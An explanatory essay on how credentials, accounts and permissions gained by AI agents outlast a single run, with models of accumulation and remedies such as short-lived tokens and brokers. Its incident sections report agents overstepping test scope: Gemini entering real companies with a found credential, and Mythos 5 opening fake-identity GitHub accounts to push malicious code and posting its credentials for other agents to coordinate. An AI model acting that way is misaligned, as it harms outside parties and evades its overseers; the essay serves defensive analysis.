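# How Access and Resources Gained by an AI Agent Persist from One Run to the Next

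## What an episode is and what it means for access to outlast one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, send messages and call other companies' services. To do this it needs access, usually in the form of passwords, keys, accounts and permissions, and it may gain more while it works, for example by registering an account or starting a server. Agents mostly work in stretches with a beginning and an end. When a stretch ends, some of the access may disappear with the machine the agent was using, while the rest stays valid and can be used in a later stretch, depending on where it is held.

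### What an agent consists of

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for undoing agents' actions, describes how agents usually run. A program called the agent harness sends the model a context, which consists of the model's instructions, its earlier actions and the results of its tool calls. The harness reads the model's output, runs any tool the model has requested, adds the result to the context and repeats the process. Some tools act on the local machine, and others reach remote services, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for services that offer tools to agents. Many harnesses run the local tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox is typically a container, which the harness starts from a prepared image of files and software and removes when the task ends.

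*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the agent literature up to August 2026, adds the delegator, the person or institution that delegates the work. Its unit of analysis has four parts: model, harness, environment and delegator. The harness handles credentials (data that proves the right to act, such as a password or key). Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model can hold broad credentials while one that reasons well has no authority to act. Access therefore comes with the configuration, and replacing the model does not by itself remove it.

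### Episodes, runs, sessions and tasks

The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to a terminal state. The environment then resets to a standard starting state, as when chess pieces go back to their squares, or to one newly drawn from a fixed distribution. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

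Research on language-model agents has adopted this scheme. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for agents, drawing a task starts an episode and fixes both the text in the model's context and the initial state of the environment. In *PABU* (2026), another paper on training agents, an episode runs from a user's query until the agent gives a final answer or reaches its step limit. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), contrasts agent training with the earlier preference-based kind, in which an episode was one prompt and one response. An episode with a hundred tool calls can leave a good deal behind in the outside world, whereas a single response without tools leaves nothing there.

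The independence of episodes is a mathematical assumption that engineers have to make true. We can write the state of the world at the end of a run as a pair (L, X), where L is everything the reset restores and X is everything else. The reset returns L to its fixed starting value L₀ and leaves X unchanged, so the next run starts from (L₀, X). Whatever the run changed in X is external state, and the clearest example is an account on another company's service.

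Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish local state, the files and processes in the sandbox, from remote state, which a service provider owns and the agent can see and change only through the provider's interface. They note that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't either, and the agent's local report can end up contradicting the database. "External state" is a little broader than their "remote state" because it depends on which reset is used. A file on the agent's own machine is external state if it is on a disk that the reset leaves unchanged.

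People rarely speak of episodes in deployment. The corresponding unit is the run, a stretch of agent activity from a starting state to a stopping point. A session is a stretch of interaction, such as one chat or one login, and a task is a piece of work someone wants done, which may take several runs. These units can end at different times. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a nightly report and then closes the chat, which ends the session. The container may keep running until a timeout stops it, the access token may stay valid for another hour, and the scheduled job will start every night until someone deletes it.

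Data on a single machine can last for different lengths of time. In *Quine* (2026), a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, a process's memory is lost when it exits. Child processes inherit their own copies of its environment variables. Files outlast all of these processes, and other processes can read them if permissions allow. A key saved to a file therefore remains after the process exits, unlike one held only in memory.

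### Four conditions for carry-over

Carry-over is the access and resources from earlier runs that a new run can actually use. Deciding what a run can actually use takes a test, and the following one is a working definition, not an established standard. An item left behind by one run is carry-over for a later run if:

1. the item still exists;
2. the later run can reach it, through a network, a filesystem or some other route;
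3. the later run can find it, because its context, its memory or a search points there;
4. the later run can use it, which for a key means that the service still accepts it.

If the harness deletes a container that held the only copy of a valid key, the provider would still accept the key, but no later run can reach a copy. The key is therefore not carry-over. It is still a risk, because anyone who copied it before the deletion could still use it. If a log that later runs can read also held a copy, the key would be carry-over.

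An expired key in a shared folder still exists as a file, and later runs can open the folder and immediately find the key by listing the contents. It fails on use because the provider rejects it. A note beside it naming the account and the service would be a separate item with its own test.

Whether access has outlasted an episode is always judged for a particular item and a particular later run. For example, if a cloud server keeps running but nobody wrote down its address, an agent that can contact only the addresses it already has can't reach it, but an agent with permission to list the account's servers can find it with one command.

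Breaking any of the four conditions stops carry-over, though some ways of breaking them are more reliable than others. Hiding an item works only until a run searches properly, and deletion removes only the copies somebody knows about. Revocation, which makes a credential invalid before its expiry date, disables every copy at once because the provider does the checking. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system designed to make an agent persist. It moves the agent from one host to another and uses local guards to stop the old copy from acting. Zhao and Zhao concede that these guards don't cover a detached copy with its own working credentials. Stopping that copy requires revocation or some other check at the provider or an outside authority.

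### Who inherits, and what does not count

The run that picks up an item may belong to a different agent from the one that left it. Zhao and Zhao separate several operations that people tend to lump together as "resuming": restarting a process, reopening a session, migrating to a new model or host, replicating a checkpoint so that two copies run at once, and forking off an independently governed agent. These differences affect access. After a replication, for example, both running copies carry the same identifier, and if the checkpoint included a key, both have it.

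They also report a case in which one installed agent kept its identity, memory, code revision and past task records through a change of host, a change of chat application and a switch from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) to Claude (Anthropic's). This is a single case on their own system, and their design can leave secrets out of the transfer for the new host to supply. Still, it shows that a different model can inherit stored records. Inheriting records from a shared folder is simpler, since a run needs only read access.

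Skills in a model's weights are separate from the access and resources discussed here. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and may make the model better at configuring servers. That skill is part of the weights, so resetting the environment doesn't remove it, but it doesn't give the model access to any account. A script that the agent saved to disk does count as a resource, because it is stored in a specific place and another model could run it.

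One long uninterrupted run is also not an example of carry-over, however much access the agent gathers, because the agent never crosses from one run to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state in language-model agents, makes a related distinction. In its terms, an agent that runs around the clock but clears all its state between requests is episodic, while one that wakes once a day and acts on what it stored the day before is "always-on".

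Readers of the AI safety literature are most likely to miss the distinction between access carrying over and a model intending it to. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether models might behave well in training to get power later. He identifies one prerequisite as a beyond-episode goal, which means that the model cares about what its actions lead to after the episode ends. (He adds that the span over which training pushes a model to optimize need not be the span developers intuitively call an episode.) Carry-over requires no such goal, since an agent that never logs out leaves a live login behind. A model that cared a great deal about later runs would still achieve nothing through carry-over if every item failed one of the four conditions. The two questions also call for different evidence, since an auditor can find out whether a key still works by asking the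 provider, without settling what the model wanted.

### What kinds of things persist

Ding and colleagues describe an "episodic contract" in which an agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, delivers a result and resets. This lets a designer assess safety one episode at a time, checking only that the current prompt contains nothing harmful and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. Retained state breaks the contract because a record from an earlier episode can authorize an action in the current one. One of their examples is a cached credential that grants access long after the user meant it to expire.

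They therefore refuse to equate persistent state with memory. Beside the familiar memory types (past events, facts, preferences, learned procedures) they list seven others.

| State beyond memory | What it holds | What goes wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and task ledger | Open commitments, deadlines, half-finished operations | The agent resumes work that somebody has cancelled or completed |
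| Policy and permission | Consent, access rights, roles, safety constraints | A permission for one purpose spreads to another, or one user's rights leak to another user |
| Provenance and audit | Sources, timestamps, history of changes | Summaries lose track of where a fact came from |
| Shared and social memory | Team knowledge and group threads that several parties can write to | One bad entry spreads to every agent that reads it |
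| Trigger | Conditions for acting without a prompt | The agent acts when it should not, or fails to act when it should |
| Tool and credential | API tokens, access scopes, live connections | A token outlives the consent behind it |
| External commitments | Payments, messages, deleted files, records in other systems | A restart repeats the action, and often nothing can literally undo it |

The survey divides this into three layers. Object state is what the agent carries forward, such as a fact or an open task. A governance envelope surrounds it and determines whether an object may influence an action. This envelope includes authority, scope, credentials and deletion handles. The outer layer consists of external commitments, which are effects in the world that the agent no longer owns but that should remain traceable to the records behind them.

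Research has concentrated on how agents write and retrieve stored state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rolling back. Only 72 address authority, meaning what permits a piece of state to influence an action. Ding and colleagues did the coding themselves and call the collection a scoped map, not a census. The counts are good evidence of what researchers have studied, but little evidence of how deployed products behave.

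The survey argues that leaving agent state ungoverned needs to be justified when that state is both retained and consequential. This answers a possible objection to its emphasis on rollback and authorization. These controls may be rare because most agent state is disposable and many agents serve one trusted user, in which case the burden of heavy controls would outweigh their benefit. A working key to a company's production database clearly meets both conditions, but a key to a throwaway test database probably does not.

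In one respect, the episodic contract is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest in their survey. They hold that an episodic agent satisfies their governance rules automatically because it forgets everything, but this covers only what the agent itself holds. Deleting a container doesn't cancel tokens or close accounts at the services the agent has used. An agent can be fully episodic by their definition, with no lasting identity or memory, and still leave something in a shared folder that a different agent finds the next day.

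Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence by what continues rather than by type of record. Interaction persistence keeps a conversation's state from turn to turn. Task persistence lets work pause and resume. Episodic memory stores observations across encounters. Skill persistence keeps executable procedures, as in Voyager, an agent that built a library of code while exploring Minecraft. Environmental persistence means that the world stays changed, or keeps changing, while the agent is not observing it. Authority persistence means that the agent keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction.

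The two schemes overlap but classify some things differently. Zhu and Cai count a server that an agent left running as environmental persistence, while the survey counts it as an external commitment. They also treat a standing permission as its own kind of persistence, while the survey treats it mainly as a condition attached to other state. Separating permissions in this way is more useful for studying access because it keeps evidence about memory from being mistaken for evidence about authority. An agent may remember everything about a system it can no longer enter, or hold a valid permission that its memory doesn't record.

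They also argue that durable permissions carry a different kind of risk from durable memory. A scheduled agent that can modify live systems may encounter changed policies, outdated assumptions, or people not considered in its original instructions. They recommend that such authority come with explicit conditions for renewal, a way to revoke it, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. They support this recommendation with reasoning, but their review does not measure how often lasting permissions cause harm.

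### How a stock of access builds up

One leftover key may be a minor matter, but runs repeat. A small model shows how the leftovers add up. Let each run gain n items on average, and let each item on hand survive to the next run with probability p, where surviving means meeting all four conditions for that run. Write Sₖ for the expected stock at the start of run k, with S₁ = 0. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = p(Sₖ + n)

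and the stock settles where one run's losses equal its gains, at

S = np / (1 − p).

With n = 2, the stock settles at 0.22 items when p = 0.1, at 2 when p = 0.5 and at 18 when p = 0.9. At p = 1 nothing is lost, so the stock grows by two items a run without limit. These values are illustrative. When p is close to 1, survival affects the size of the stock more than acquisition does. Starting from p = 0.9, halving n cuts the stock from 18 to 9, while lowering p to 0.8 cuts it to 8.

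The stock also takes time to build. At p = 0.9, it reaches only about 7.4 after five runs, so a test of five consecutive runs would show less than half of the eventual level.

The formula simplifies by treating n and p as constant, although a token with a fixed lifetime works until it expires and never afterwards. It also counts every item equally, even though one administrator's key can matter more than fifty read-only keys. The average is still correct if items don't survive independently, but it can then be misleading. If a reset either wipes everything or fails completely, some runs start with nothing and a few start with several times the average.

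The formula also assumes that existing access does not help an agent gain more. If each item the agent holds leads to r more per run, the stock settles at np / (1 − p(1 + r)). With n = 2, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the stock settles at 180 instead of 18. If p(1 + r) is 1 or more, the stock keeps growing.

Using a single survival probability p for every item is the most misleading simplification. Items survive through different channels, and the probability varies widely between them. A channel is any place or mechanism through which something gained in one run can be used in a later one. If an agent gains two items in each run, and one survives with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, the average of 0.5 implies a stock of 2 items. The actual stock is 0.11 plus 9, or about 9.1, and nearly all of it comes through the channel with the 0.9 survival probability.

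## Credentials and accounts that stay valid after a run

Deleting a container does not cancel credentials or accounts at the services an agent has used. A copy of a credential stored outside the container keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, which can take an hour or several years. Accounts usually have no expiry date.

### From issue to revocation

Many agents prove their rights with bearer tokens. A bearer token is a string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it, much as a cinema accepts a ticket with no name on it. Services commonly issue these tokens under OAuth, a family of standards that also lies behind the screens asking a user whether an app may read their calendar. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, a paper on controlling what agents may do, note that the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth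 too. A typical token goes through these steps:

1. A user logs in to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens for a service, and approves certain rights for the agent. The server issues an access token with those rights and an expiry time, often an hour away. In many cases it issues a refresh token as well.
2. The harness presents the access token with each request. The service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its rights cover the request. It doesn't check who sent it.
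3. After the expiry time the service rejects the access token. Nobody has to remember to switch anything off.
4. The harness sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which returns a new access token without asking the user again. Some servers replace the refresh token at the same time, so that the old one stops working.
5. The user or an administrator can revoke a token early by telling the server to stop honoring it.

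Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some services check every token with the authorization server, so a revoked token fails the next time it is used. Others accept self-contained tokens, which are digitally signed and include their own access rights and expiry time. A service can verify the signature without contacting the server, which is faster, but it will accept a revoked token until it expires unless the service also checks a list of revoked tokens. This is one reason to make self-contained tokens expire quickly.

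Many services also offer API keys, which are simpler. The user generates a key on a settings page and pastes it into the agent's configuration, and the agent presents it much as it would an access token. The key often has no expiry date, so it doesn't need refreshing and works until somebody revokes it.

### Which credentials can replace the others

Credentials differ in what a holder can make with them. The table ranks four by this measure, from the weakest to the strongest.

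| Credential | What a holder can create | What may still work after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Nothing new | The refresh token, the account login and the signing key |
| Refresh token | New access tokens | The account login, the signing key and, on some services, access tokens already issued |
| Login to an account that can issue tokens | New access and refresh tokens, API keys, sometimes further accounts | The signing key, and any tokens or keys that the service doesn't cancel along with the login |
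| Signing key | Tokens that the service takes for genuine, in the name of any identity the key covers | Accounts and API keys that somebody created with such tokens |

An operator who finds an agent's access token in a log file can revoke it, but if the log also contains the refresh token, the next run can exchange that for a new access token. (OAuth allows the server to revoke both together but doesn't require it.) Revoking the refresh token as well doesn't help if the agent saved the account's password, because a later run can log in and approve a new set of tokens. Changing the password prevents that, but anyone with a copy of the signing key can still create a token in the account's name and choose its expiry date. The authorization server has no record of such a token, so nobody can look it up and revoke it.

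The operator can replace the signing key, and the service will then reject every token signed with the old one, including those of legitimate users, who all have to log in again. Anything already made with the forged tokens, such as a new administrator account, will remain. Cleanup therefore has to start with the strongest leaked credential and then work through everything made from it. The OpenAI incident of 2026, which is covered under shared infrastructure, involved both a signing key and administrator accounts.

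The ranking measures regeneration and is a poor guide to damage. An agent can do more harm in ten minutes with an access token for a hospital's live database than in a year with the login to an empty test account. API keys have no fixed place in the ranking, since some can only read one table and others can create more keys. Replacing every credential still leaves the account's permissions unchanged, and these are a separate way for access to persist.

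### How many later runs a credential can serve

Let r be the number of runs a day, and let L be the number of days until a leftover credential expires or somebody revokes it, whichever comes first. Up to rL later runs start while the credential still works. If only a share q of them can reach and find it, at most qrL runs could use it. The figures below assume 200 runs a day.

| Time until expiry or revocation | Later runs, if all can find it | Later runs, if one in 1,000 can |
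|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 2 | 0.002 |
| 1 hour | about 8 | 0.008 |
| 1 day | 200 | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 18,000 | 18 |
| 1 year | 73,000 | 73 |

These runs could use the credential, though most of them may have no reason to. L has to be the lifetime of the strongest credential left behind. If a one-hour access token is left alongside a refresh token that lasts 90 days, the exposure is 18,000 runs rather than eight.

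The same product also gives the number of credentials valid at once, which settles at nrL if each run leaves n credentials with a fixed lifetime of L days. This is the fixed-lifetime version of the earlier formula, which assumed a constant chance of survival from one run to the next. Leaving one year-long key per run results in 73,000 valid keys after the first year, compared with about eight valid tokens at any time if each run leaves one hour-long token.

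The share q depends on where the copy of the key is. If the only copy was in a deleted container, q is zero. If the copy is in a log that one team's agents can read, q is the fraction of runs that belong to that team. If it is in a public code repository, q could approach one for agents that have internet access and look for credentials.

Tests of Google's Gemini in May 2026 suggest that agents find credentials that still work. According to a commentary column in SC Media, Gemini got into three real companies during a security test run by the firm Irregular. In two of them it used a working credential it had found in a public code repository, and in the third it guessed a password. Irregular reportedly got similar results with models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google confirmed the episode in September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that all three companies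 had been told and that Gemini had stopped once it was inside. The column doesn't report whether the companies revoked the two credentials.

Somebody else had left the credentials in these cases, so nothing passed from one agent run to another. The cases still bear on q because Gemini had no note from an earlier run about where to look. An operator who relies on an agent not knowing about a key in later runs is assuming that the agent won't search for it. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two credentials, both from one opinion column whose author argues that old, unrevoked credentials are the real problem.

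### How long leaked secrets keep working

The most direct evidence on L comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools that find exposed secrets (passwords, keys and tokens). GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. It also retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian describes this as four years of exposure, although it was little more than three for a secret found in December 2022. At 200 runs a day, three years is 219,000 runs.

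GitGuardian reports that 66% of secrets found in 2023 were still valid, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The more recent secrets have had less time to become invalid. If the yearly groups behave alike, owners who revoke a leaked secret mostly do so within the first year, and secrets still valid after that tend to stay valid. Of the 2022 secrets still valid at the start of 2025, only about 9% stopped working during the year. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

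GitGuardian says secrets stay valid because they are hard to replace. Teams have copied a secret into build systems, container images and several repositories, and changing it in one place breaks the others, so they leave it alone. Data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that harvested secrets from developers' machines, supports the claim that secrets are widely copied. GitGuardian analyzed the secrets stolen from 6,943 machines and found at least 3,760 that still worked, each stored in roughly eight places on the same machine. Deleting the file where an agent saved a key may well leave seven other copies. Of the machines, 59% were build runners, which compile and test code automatically, rather than personal computers.

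Owners don't always respond when they are told about a leak. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys, the secret halves of the key pairs behind website certificates. Fewer than 10% answered. The two companies then contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, and the authorities revoked all of them. An issuer can revoke a certificate without the owner's cooperation, but it has to learn of the leak first.

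It is less clear how far the 64% applies to agents, because people leaked these secrets in 2022, before agents wrote much code. GitGuardian doesn't say how many secrets it retested. It included only secrets that it could check with the provider and that worked at the first check, so the survival rate for all leaked secrets must be somewhat lower. Using its own risk models, it also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets matter little, for instance because they open a test environment. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the result, but it relies on providers to confirm whether a key works, which leaves less room for spin than an opinion poll would.

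GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. Commit size may explain much of the difference. For most of the year, the agent's commits had about twice as many lines, so the rate per line may have been about the same. GitGuardian also points out that a developer decides what to commit.

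A harness that uses the Model Context Protocol reads a file listing the services to connect to, and many popular setup guides put the key directly in that file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked at the time. Every run that starts from the file has the key, so q is one by design for those runs.

### What operators leave switched on

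In a survey by 1Password, which sells password managers and access tools, 40% of the developers said they grant agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task is done (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). The online survey ran from May 26 to June 3, 2026, and covered 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in development, so the 40% is about 200 people.

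This figure is a share of developers, not of agents or credentials, so a developer who leaves one harmless test key active counts the same as one who leaves every credential active. Some persistent access is deliberate, as when an agent has to run every night. In a separate question about non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys, 34% of all respondents said their company had left credentials active longer than intended or failed to rotate them. That wording excludes the deliberate cases but isn't limited to agents.

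Outages and delays help explain the habit. In the same survey, 38% reported that these identities had caused outages or delays through problems such as expired or revoked credentials. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and nobody noticed. A team that has been through this has a reason to choose credentials that never expire, and any harm from that choice appears only later, if at all.

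1Password has an unusually direct interest in the result. The survey came out on July 28, and *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had launched a product that removes standing access. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* adds that the company is building a credential broker. This interest doesn't make the answers false, and 1Password published its sample and dates. But the company chose the questions, and the respondents came from an online panel, so 40% is better read as "a large minority" than as a precise rate.

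The security company Arrakis Security spent 12 weeks examining thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, but they still had their credentials and connections. Nineteen percent of agents used keys or tokens that were written into their configuration and never expired. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said this happens because in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes anything when people stop using it.

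Some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly, as Help Net Security points out, and a quarterly agent can look abandoned between runs. Such schedules can explain only part of the inactivity. Weekly and monthly agents never go 60 days without a run. Quarterly agents run about every 90 days, so if their start dates are spread evenly, two thirds of them will have run within the last 60 days. Only 24% of all the agents had run in that time, so quarterly agents can make up at most 36% of the total, and idle quarterly agents at most 12%. Since 76% of the agents were idle, at least 64% were idle for some other reason.

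The estimate is wrong if most quarterly agents run on the same date, such as the end of the financial quarter, and Arrakis happened to check shortly before it. The 180-day figure is safer because no quarterly agent goes 180 days between runs, though yearly jobs might. Neither figure shows whether Arrakis's customers resemble other companies. Firms that buy a product for monitoring agents probably have more agents than most, and they may have bought it because they had lost track of them.

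The three sources measure different things, so their percentages can't meaningfully be multiplied together. GitGuardian tracks secrets that leaked publicly, 1Password counts people with a particular habit, and Arrakis counts agents that have stopped running. Together they are good evidence that access commonly stays valid after it is no longer needed, but none of them measures how often a credential that an agent gained during one run still works in the next.

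### Accounts that an agent creates

An account can outlast its credentials. Most services let users reset a lost password through an email address or phone number, so whoever controls either one controls the account. When an agent registers an account, it also supplies the recovery address. If it opened a mailbox for that purpose, both accounts need to be dealt with, and the mailbox is more important because it can be used to regain access to the other account.

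An account that an agent opened at an outside service can also be hard to find and close. A company normally has a list of its staff accounts and an administrator who can close them, but this account is not on the list, and the service has only the name the agent entered. The operator may learn of the account from the agent's logs, if at all, and then has to persuade the service to close an account that isn't in the operator's name. Deleting the container leaves the account open and may destroy the only copy of the password, which would have been the operator's easiest way to log in and close it.

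In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had given several models a cyber challenge and live internet access. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's own count, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, so these rates don't describe the products that customers use.

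In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent opened several GitHub accounts under invented identities and used them to vouch for malicious code that it wanted a software maintainer to accept. The maintainer refused. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the incident lasted 34.5 hours, and the agent considered returning under a new identity after somebody questioned the code. Closing its existing accounts would not have prevented it from returning that way.

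A different Mythos 5 run is more relevant to carry-over. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that publicly posted the credentials of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the same test could find and reuse them. It later left them written instructions for coordinating. The account existed, other agents with internet access could reach it, they could find it through the posting, and the login would work as long as GitHub kept the account open. All four conditions for carry-over could therefore hold for any run that came across the posting, although this doesn't establish that another agent did log in. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of internet naming and tunneling services.

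AISI stopped the running tests and quarantined the machines within about an hour of the alert, iTnews reports. Neither step closes an account at GitHub or at a naming provider, and it is not established how many of those accounts, if any, stayed open. Because AISI quarantined the machines instead of deleting them, they may still hold the passwords investigators would need to close the accounts. AISI is also adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests, which could stop an agent from registering new accounts but would not close the ones registered in July.

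### Short-lived and bound tokens

The simplest remedy is a shorter credential lifetime. At 200 runs a day, reducing it from a year to an hour cuts the exposure from 73,000 runs to about eight, and nobody has to find the leaked copies. In the 1Password survey, 47% of respondents wanted credentials that expire after each task before they would expand their use of agents.

Short-lived tokens are harder to use in long runs. An agent that works for 34.5 hours on one-hour tokens needs a new one more than 30 times, so something has to supply them. If that is a refresh token stored in the sandbox, the operator gains little, because the agent's environment now holds a stronger credential as well. Short expiry times also don't address runs that take place at the same time, or an API key or account that the agent created while its token was valid.

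Binding a token to one workload (a particular running program) makes a copy of the token, such as one left in a log, useless by itself. The program holds a private key and proves with each request that it has the key. The service rejects any token sent without that proof. Dantuluri and Sundi list several existing standards for this, including SPIFFE, which gives each workload a cryptographic identity and replaces it automatically.

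They also tested the limits of the protection and found that the stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim's workload identity. Their paper, which is about theft, doesn't pursue what this means for carry-over between runs. If an operator gives every run of the nightly-report agent the same identity, a token left by Monday's run will work for Tuesday's, because the service treats both runs as the same workload. To prevent this, each run needs its own identity, which the issuer must stop recognizing when the run ends.

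### Brokers that keep keys out of the sandbox

A credential broker, a separate program between the agent and the services it uses, goes further by keeping the valuable keys away from the agent altogether. Dantuluri and Sundi built one in about 160 lines of Python. In their broker, a person's login creates the first token. When one agent passes part of its work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that part of the work and is bound to the agent receiving it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its limits and records who delegated what to whom. Revoking one token also invalidates all the tokens derived from it.

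The broker was compared with a setup modeled on common practice, in which the first agent gets one broad bearer credential and passes it unchanged to its helpers. Across 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised helper in that setup could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which adds little delay.

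These results show that the design works as intended in an environment that its designers, Dantuluri and Sundi, built themselves. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the code they tested. Their finding about existing tools is easier for others to check. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, come with none of the eight protections the two looked for, which include short-lived tokens and revocation that reaches every service. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules do provide short-lived tokens and restrict each one to a single server. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scenario only for LangGraph. For the others, they inspected the code or read the specification. They assessed all four on their default settings, which a careful developer can improve on.

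Anyone who obtains a broker's signing secret can issue tokens that the broker will accept. Using a broker therefore moves the strongest credential in the ranking from the agent's surroundings to the broker, where there is one thing to guard instead of hundreds. This is an improvement only if the agent can't reach the broker's machine. This was assumed in the experiment, which treated the authorization infrastructure as trusted. The broker also controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with open internet access can register an account elsewhere and receive a password that the broker never handled.

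### Closing accounts

Accounts, like tokens, can be short-lived, existing only as long as the task. According to Mitchell, the product 1Password launched in July 2026 creates an account when somebody requests access, limits it to one task and deletes it when the work is finished. That leaves no account for a later run to log in to and no recovery address to worry about. The method requires administrative rights over the service, so it suits a company's own databases and cloud systems but can't remove an account that an agent opened by itself at GitHub.

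Operators have fewer options for accounts with outside services. If agents need such accounts, the operator can require them to register with an email address on a domain it controls, and can record each account and a responsible person before the run begins. The operator can then reset the password and close the account even after the sandbox is gone. This doesn't work if an agent ignores the rule and uses another address. The remaining options are to block registration at the network or to ask the service to close the account afterwards. Even after an account is closed, self-contained tokens issued to it can keep working until they expire.

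## Permissions that stay widened

A permission is a rule that a system holds about what an identity may do. It is separate from a credential, which only shows the system who is asking. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

### Why replacing the keys isn't enough

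Suppose the nightly-report agent needs to correct a record in the sales database, and an administrator widens its access to get the job done. By the end of the evening the rules look like this:

| Identity | Object | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| report-agent | Sales database | Read | Read and write |
| Anyone with the link | Reports folder | None | Read |
| The network address of the agent's machine | Payroll server | None | Connect |

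No key appears in the table. The database keeps a separate list that links each key to an identity, so it looks up the key there and then looks up the rights of report-agent in the table. Issuing a new key changes that list, but the new key still leads to the same row in the table, which still allows writing. The other two rows don't depend on the agent's key. To undo the changes, somebody has to know what each rule was before and edit it back.

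Roles are one way a permission can outlast its purpose. Many companies attach rights to a role, such as "editor", and assign the role to people and agents. If an agent received the role for one repair and still has it when an administrator adds the payroll files to the role next month, the agent gets access to those files too. Removing the right from the role would affect everyone who has it, so the operator normally has to remove the agent's assignment instead.

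When a user consents to an application, the system records the access they approved. While that record stands, the application can often get new tokens without showing the approval screen again. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an August 2025 breach at Salesloft Drift, a marketing product that connects an AI chat agent to customers' Salesforce or Google Workspace data. The attackers used tokens issued months earlier to get into more than 700 organizations. Kolhe's short blog post indicates how much old connections can expose, but it is about stolen tokens and is not evidence of how agents behave.

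File-sharing settings and network rules can come to allow more access without anyone changing them. New files in a shared folder usually inherit the folder's sharing setting, so a folder link sent to one colleague in March may open a report written in June. A network rule that admits a machine by its address will admit a different machine if the cloud provider later reassigns the address.

The last form is the remembered approval. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what an agent may do. If the user clicks "always allow", the harness stores that answer as a rule. The rule may cover one exact command or a class of commands, and its effect depends on the product's settings. Codex alone has three approval configurations, according to *AuthorityLens* (2026).

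### Authorization decay

Authorization decay occurs when a permission stays in force after the reason for it has disappeared. An expiry date limits this but doesn't prevent it, because whoever sets the date has to guess how long the work will take. If a repair takes 20 minutes and the grant lasts 90 days, more than 99.9% of that time comes after the repair. Permissions also tend to end up too wide, because somebody complains when a narrow permission stops the work, but an overly wide one causes no error message.

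In an invented case adapted from a task in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a user asks a coding agent on Monday to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts in one file and finds that it must also change the serialization file, which converts data for sending. The harness asks the user whether the agent may write there. The user expects several such questions and selects "always allow edits to source files". The agent finishes, the tests pass and the harness deletes the container, but the new rule remains in the harness's settings on the user's computer.

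On Thursday the user asks for an update to the documentation. In this new run, the agent notices that an example doesn't match the code, and it changes the serialization file to fit the example. Monday's rule covers the edit, so no permission prompt appears and the log records the change as authorized.

All four conditions for carry-over are met. The harness loads the leftover permission automatically, as it would a key in a configuration file, so the permission applies to Thursday's run even if the agent has no information about it.

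### Ending a right when its purpose ends

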